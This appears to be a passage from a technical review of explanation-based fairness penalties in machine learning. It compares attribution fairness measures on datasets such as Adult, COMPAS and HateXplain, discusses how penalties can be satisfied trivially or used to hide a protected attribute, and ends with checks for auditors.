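The three losses without an F1 term rank as the top three on EDiff and the bottom three on GPF_FAE. Nearly constant scores would produce this pattern. They make EDiff small, but GPF_FAE's permutation test can still detect a tiny difference between the groups if it is systematic. The two measures also compare people with different counterparts (flipped copies for EDiff, similar real people for GPF_FAE), which may explain some of the disagreement.

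With F1 in the loss, adding the EDiff term improved the GPF_FAE rank only when the parity term was also included. The rank went from 4.17 to 3.47 with the parity term and from 4.21 to 4.66 without it. The standard errors are just under 0.2, so the change without the parity term could be noise.

Neither GCIG nor CEC has been tested with another explainer. In the CEC paper, Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that SHAP might give different results and leave the comparison to future work. Their two papers include the same ordinary network and the same five outcome methods on German Credit and Adult, so we can check whether GCIG and CEC agree on those six. The correlation between their average scores is 0.98 on Adult and −0.57 on German Credit. Neither figure is precise, because each is based on only six points from separate experiments, but they do show that a low GCIG score doesn't guarantee a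 low CEC score.

### Training on human rationales

The experiment in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses two explainers for evaluation but not for training. Its dataset is HateXplain, which contains 20,148 social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators also marked the words that justified their label (the rationale) and the groups each post targeted.

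The measure is about the quality of explanations. An explanation is plausible if the words with high attributions are the ones that people marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation fairness gap is the difference in average plausibility between the target groups with the highest and lowest averages. Because this gap depends on the explainer and takes a maximum over groups, Talukdar and colleagues consider it unsuitable for training. They fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model, on a different loss:

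$$L=L_{\text{task}}+0.2\,L_{\text{rationale}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adversary}}.$$

The rationale term trains an extra output to predict which words people marked. The adversary is a small classifier trained to predict the target group from the network's internal representation of the post. During backpropagation, the program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the rest of the network. This trains the network to make the group harder to predict from that representation.

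The gap fell under both explainers:

| Training loss | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.058 | 0.049 | 74.8 |
| Task + rationale | 0.052 | 0.043 | 75.6 |
| Task + adversary | 0.036 | 0.028 | 75.9 |
| All three | 0.030 | 0.020 | 76.3 |

Despite the paper's title, most of the reduction came from the adversary. The rationale term mainly made explanations more plausible for everyone.

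The evidence from integrated gradients is much stronger than that from SHAP. Talukdar and colleagues scored 26,721 combinations of post and target group with integrated gradients but only 1,400 with SHAP. Their effect sizes imply that plausibility has a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 175 SHAP scores in each of eight groups, chance would produce a gap of about 0.05 even if the true averages were equal. In their main comparison, the differences under SHAP weren't statistically significant even for ordinary RoBERTa (p = 0.071). Under integrated gradients, the p-value rose from below 0.0001 for ordinary RoBERTa to 0.041 for the full method.

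The experiment used a single random seed, and ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy is 69.2 per cent in the main comparison but 74.8 per cent in the ablation. The results also cover only explanations and overall performance, so they don't show whether the classifier's errors became more equal across groups.

### Empty solutions

A network can satisfy an explanation penalty without treating people more alike. The simplest way to satisfy the penalty is to give everyone the same prediction, and common performance measures can fail to reveal this. On German Credit, an F1 near 0.82 doesn't show that a model is useful, because approving everyone gives 0.8235. The ordinary network in the CEC experiments had 0.826.

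Accuracy has the same problem on LSAT, the bar exam data. Germino and colleagues list 8.07 students who passed for each one who failed, so predicting that everyone passes is right 89.0 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues' penalised network was right 89.5 per cent of the time, and the ordinary network 89.9 per cent. Some of the fall in the parity gap, from 0.201 to 0.063, could therefore come from predicting that more people pass. AUC would show whether the network can still rank students, but it can rank them well while putting every score above the threshold, so reports should give both the AUC and each group's rate of positive predictions.

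Shrinking the attributions can also satisfy a penalty that doesn't normalise them. Cross-entropy counteracts this because shrinking them moves every probability towards 0.5, but a large enough $\lambda$ can outweigh that effect. Dividing the distance by the average total size of the attributions can reveal the shrinkage. In the loan example with $g=1$, the man's absolute attributions add up to 3 and the woman's to 5, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change this ratio.

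A network can also move its reliance from the protected attribute to a correlated feature. The size of the outcome gap can help to detect this. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of each group with a positive true label. Then

$$\text{parity gap}=|\pi_1-\pi_0|\,|t-f| .$$

Any additional gap means that the groups have different error rates.

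The synthetic dataset of Wang and colleagues is a good test because it includes a noisy copy of the protected attribute that a network could use as a proxy. By construction, about 65 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other have a positive label. Positive and negative labels are equally common, so the penalised network's accuracy of 87.2 per cent means that $t-f=0.744$. The formula then gives a gap of 0.223, and the actual gap was 0.222, as one would expect if the network used neither the attribute nor its copy. For the ordinary network, the formula gives 0.232, but the actual gap was 0.336. The penalty seems to have removed the whole excess, which is the best evidence in these experiments that lowering the substitute can change how a model treats the groups.

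The result on COMPAS is the opposite. The difference between the groups' rates of reoffending is 0.132, and an accuracy of 68.3 per cent implies that $t-f$ is about 0.37, so the formula gives a gap of about 0.05. The penalised network had a gap of 0.261, despite a GPF_FAE of 0.982 and SHAP values for race close to zero. Other features must therefore account for most of the gap. Some of them, such as prior offences, may be legitimate predictors or may partly reflect differences in policing, and attributions can't show which.

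### Hiding a protected attribute

The same freedom allows someone to conceal a protected attribute deliberately. Suppose that every man in a lender's records is listed as a husband and every woman as a wife. Code both sex and husband as 1 for men and 0 for women, and let the score be

$$s\cdot\text{sex}+(1.5-s)\cdot\text{husband}.$$

The input gradient for sex is $s$, and so is the difference between a man's and a woman's SHAP value for sex if the explainer fills in features independently. But the lender can set $s$ to 1.5, 0 or even −3, and every man in the records will still score 1.5 and every woman 0. The choice would change scores only for records that never occur, such as a female husband.

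Real features are seldom perfect copies, but they can be close enough to have the same effect. *Explainability for fair machine learning* describes how Dimanov and colleagues (2020) retrained models with a penalty on the protected attribute's influence. The attribute's apparent importance fell, but the predictions hardly changed. Some of the fairness penalties in the previous sections are similar, so a developer could conceal a model's dependence on a protected attribute without intending to. For example, after the Adult network switched from sex to marital status and relationship, its scores no longer depended functionally on sex, since flipping sex didn't change them. They still depended on sex statistically, since men and women still received different scores.

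Other attacks target the explainer. According to Popoola and Sheppard's survey, Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's owner can manipulate SHAP and LIME explanations to hide discrimination, and Anders and colleagues (2020) proved that no explanation method in a broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The husband example suggests why such results are possible, since many explainers use artificial records and the owner can choose the model's scores for them.

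An explainer that fills in unknown features realistically, given the known ones, would avoid this particular trick. It computes $v(S)$ only from the scores of people who could exist, and those scores are the same for every $s$. In the example, sex and husband would each account for 0.75 of the difference between a man and a woman. But such an explainer requires an accurate model of the data, and it can give an attribution to a feature the model never uses.

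Another reply is to use the fairness Shapley values from *Explainability for fair machine learning*, which divide up the parity gap itself. In the example, the groups' average scores differ by 1.5, of which sex contributes $s$ and husband contributes $1.5-s$. The owner can shift the attribution from one feature to the other, but the total stays at 1.5 unless the average scores get closer.

This protects the total, but anyone with the scores can compute the total without Shapley values. The owner can still manipulate the individual contributions, which are needed to show how the gap arises. If the groups already have equal average scores, the total is zero and can't be used to detect unequal reasoning.

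### The link between outcomes and explanations

In the GCIG paper, Popoola and Sheppard tested whether unequal reasoning usually leads to unequal outcomes, in which case one could measure outcomes and skip the explanations. Across 140 trained models (seven methods, four datasets and five folds), the equalised odds gap and GCIG had a correlation of 0.244, so one explained only 5.9 per cent of the variation in the other ($R^2=0.059$). Controlling for F1 made no difference.

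| Dataset | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.383 | 0.023 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.263 | 0.128 |
| Adult | −0.018 | 0.918 |
| COMPAS | −0.117 | 0.503 |

Even the German Credit result may depend on FairX, the method trained to reduce both quantities. Across the methods' averages on that dataset, the correlation is 0.65 with FairX and 0.06 without it. A link would have been hard to detect on COMPAS, because five of the seven methods had the same average equalised odds gap.

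Some of the explanation scores are also puzzling. One of the seven methods, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, only adjusts decision thresholds, so the underlying network's attributions should stay the same. Yet its GCIG on Adult was 0.248, compared with 0.191 for the ordinary network, and its score in the CEC experiments on synthetic data was 0.601, compared with 0.293. Adjusting thresholds can't explain these differences, though they could arise if the base network was trained differently. This weakens the CEC paper's argument that outcome methods make reasoning less consistent.

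The relationship between explanation fairness and outcome fairness may also be nonlinear. Wang and colleagues varied the protected attribute's weight in logistic regressions from negative to positive values. GPF_FAE was highest at a weight of zero and fell on both sides. The parity gap was smallest at a negative weight, where favouring the disadvantaged group offset the differences in the data. Moving from that weight towards zero therefore made the explanations fairer but the outcomes less fair.

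Outcome penalties can push models into this range. Wang and colleagues trained networks with three standard methods for reducing the parity gap. All three reduced it considerably, but GPF_FAE stayed near zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where ordinary training had given relatively similar explanations, these methods made the explanations unequal. The SHAP values for the protected attribute now favoured the disadvantaged group.

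The correlation may be weak because equal outcomes and consistent reasoning are separate goals. A lender might want equal approval rates and also want to judge everyone by the same criteria, but these aims can conflict if applicants' circumstances differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard favour this interpretation, and the logistic regressions support it.

The other reading is that the explanation measures don't have a clear meaning. If they all captured consistent reasoning, they should agree with each other. Across the average ranks of the nine methods tested by Germino and colleagues, EDiff has a correlation of 0.18 with GPF_FAE, the other explanation measure, and 0.57 with demographic parity. Nine methods are too few for a precise estimate, especially since three are versions of the same proposal. But under the separate-goods reading, EDiff should correlate more strongly with GPF_FAE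 than with demographic parity.

The explainer can also create a difference that isn't in the model. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. They measured fidelity, here meaning how closely a simple explanatory model reproduces the original model's predictions. Fidelity differed by up to 7 per cent between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 per cent below the overall average.

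They also prove that the explanatory model's parity gap differs from the original model's by exactly the difference in average error between the groups. Suppose a model gives men and women the same average score of 0.60. If the explanatory model's scores are on average 0.03 too high for men and 0.03 too low for women, it will show a gap of 0.06 where the original has none. Approximate explainers can make this error, but exact SHAP values can't, because they always add up to the right score.

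Whether lowering the substitute makes the model fairer depends on the measure. On the synthetic data, GPF_FAE improved and the network did change how it treated the groups. GCIG is harder to interpret, because a model that applies the same rule to everyone can still have a high score.

### Checks to ask for

Anyone considering a model trained with an explanation penalty can ask for four checks, each also run on an ordinary network for comparison.

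1. **Use a second explainer.** For a model trained on input gradients this could be SHAP, and for one trained on SHAP it could be integrated gradients. Both networks should use the same people and baseline rows. The report should include the distance relative to the average size of the attributions, to reveal shrinking, and any approximate explainer's fidelity for each group. A few hundred people are enough to keep the computation short, though small samples can miss modest differences.

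2. **Flip the protected attribute.** Keep everything else about each person the same, and record the average change in score and the share of decisions that change. In the loan example, the test misses only applicants whose income equals their debt. Failing this test is strong evidence that the model uses the attribute. Passing is weak evidence of fairness, because any model without the attribute among its inputs passes automatically.

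3. **Look for proxies.** Try to predict the protected attribute from the model's scores, and compare the parity gap with the one that equal error rates would produce. If the actual gap is much larger, as on COMPAS, retrain without each suspected proxy and see how the gap and the accuracy change. On Adult, marital status and relationship are obvious candidates. The formula for the gap takes the labels as correct, so it can't detect bias in the labels themselves.

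4. **Compare with a plain outcome penalty at equal accuracy.** *Explainability for fair machine learning* shows a useful format, which lists each method's accuracy at a series of limits on the parity gap. On Adult, with a limit of 0.10, every outcome method reached between 84.65 and 84.74 per cent. The input-gradient penalty of Wang and colleagues had an accuracy of 84.0 per cent and a gap of 0.154, which is worse on both counts, although the networks and data splits differed.

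A fair version of the last comparison would use the same network and data split for both penalties, try the same number of penalty weights for each, and include a network without the protected attribute. Among models with equal accuracy, the explanation penalty is worth its extra computation if it makes attributions more similar under the second explainer, or reduces reliance on proxies, without a much larger parity gap. If the outcome penalty or the network without the attribute does just as well, the simpler method is the better choice.
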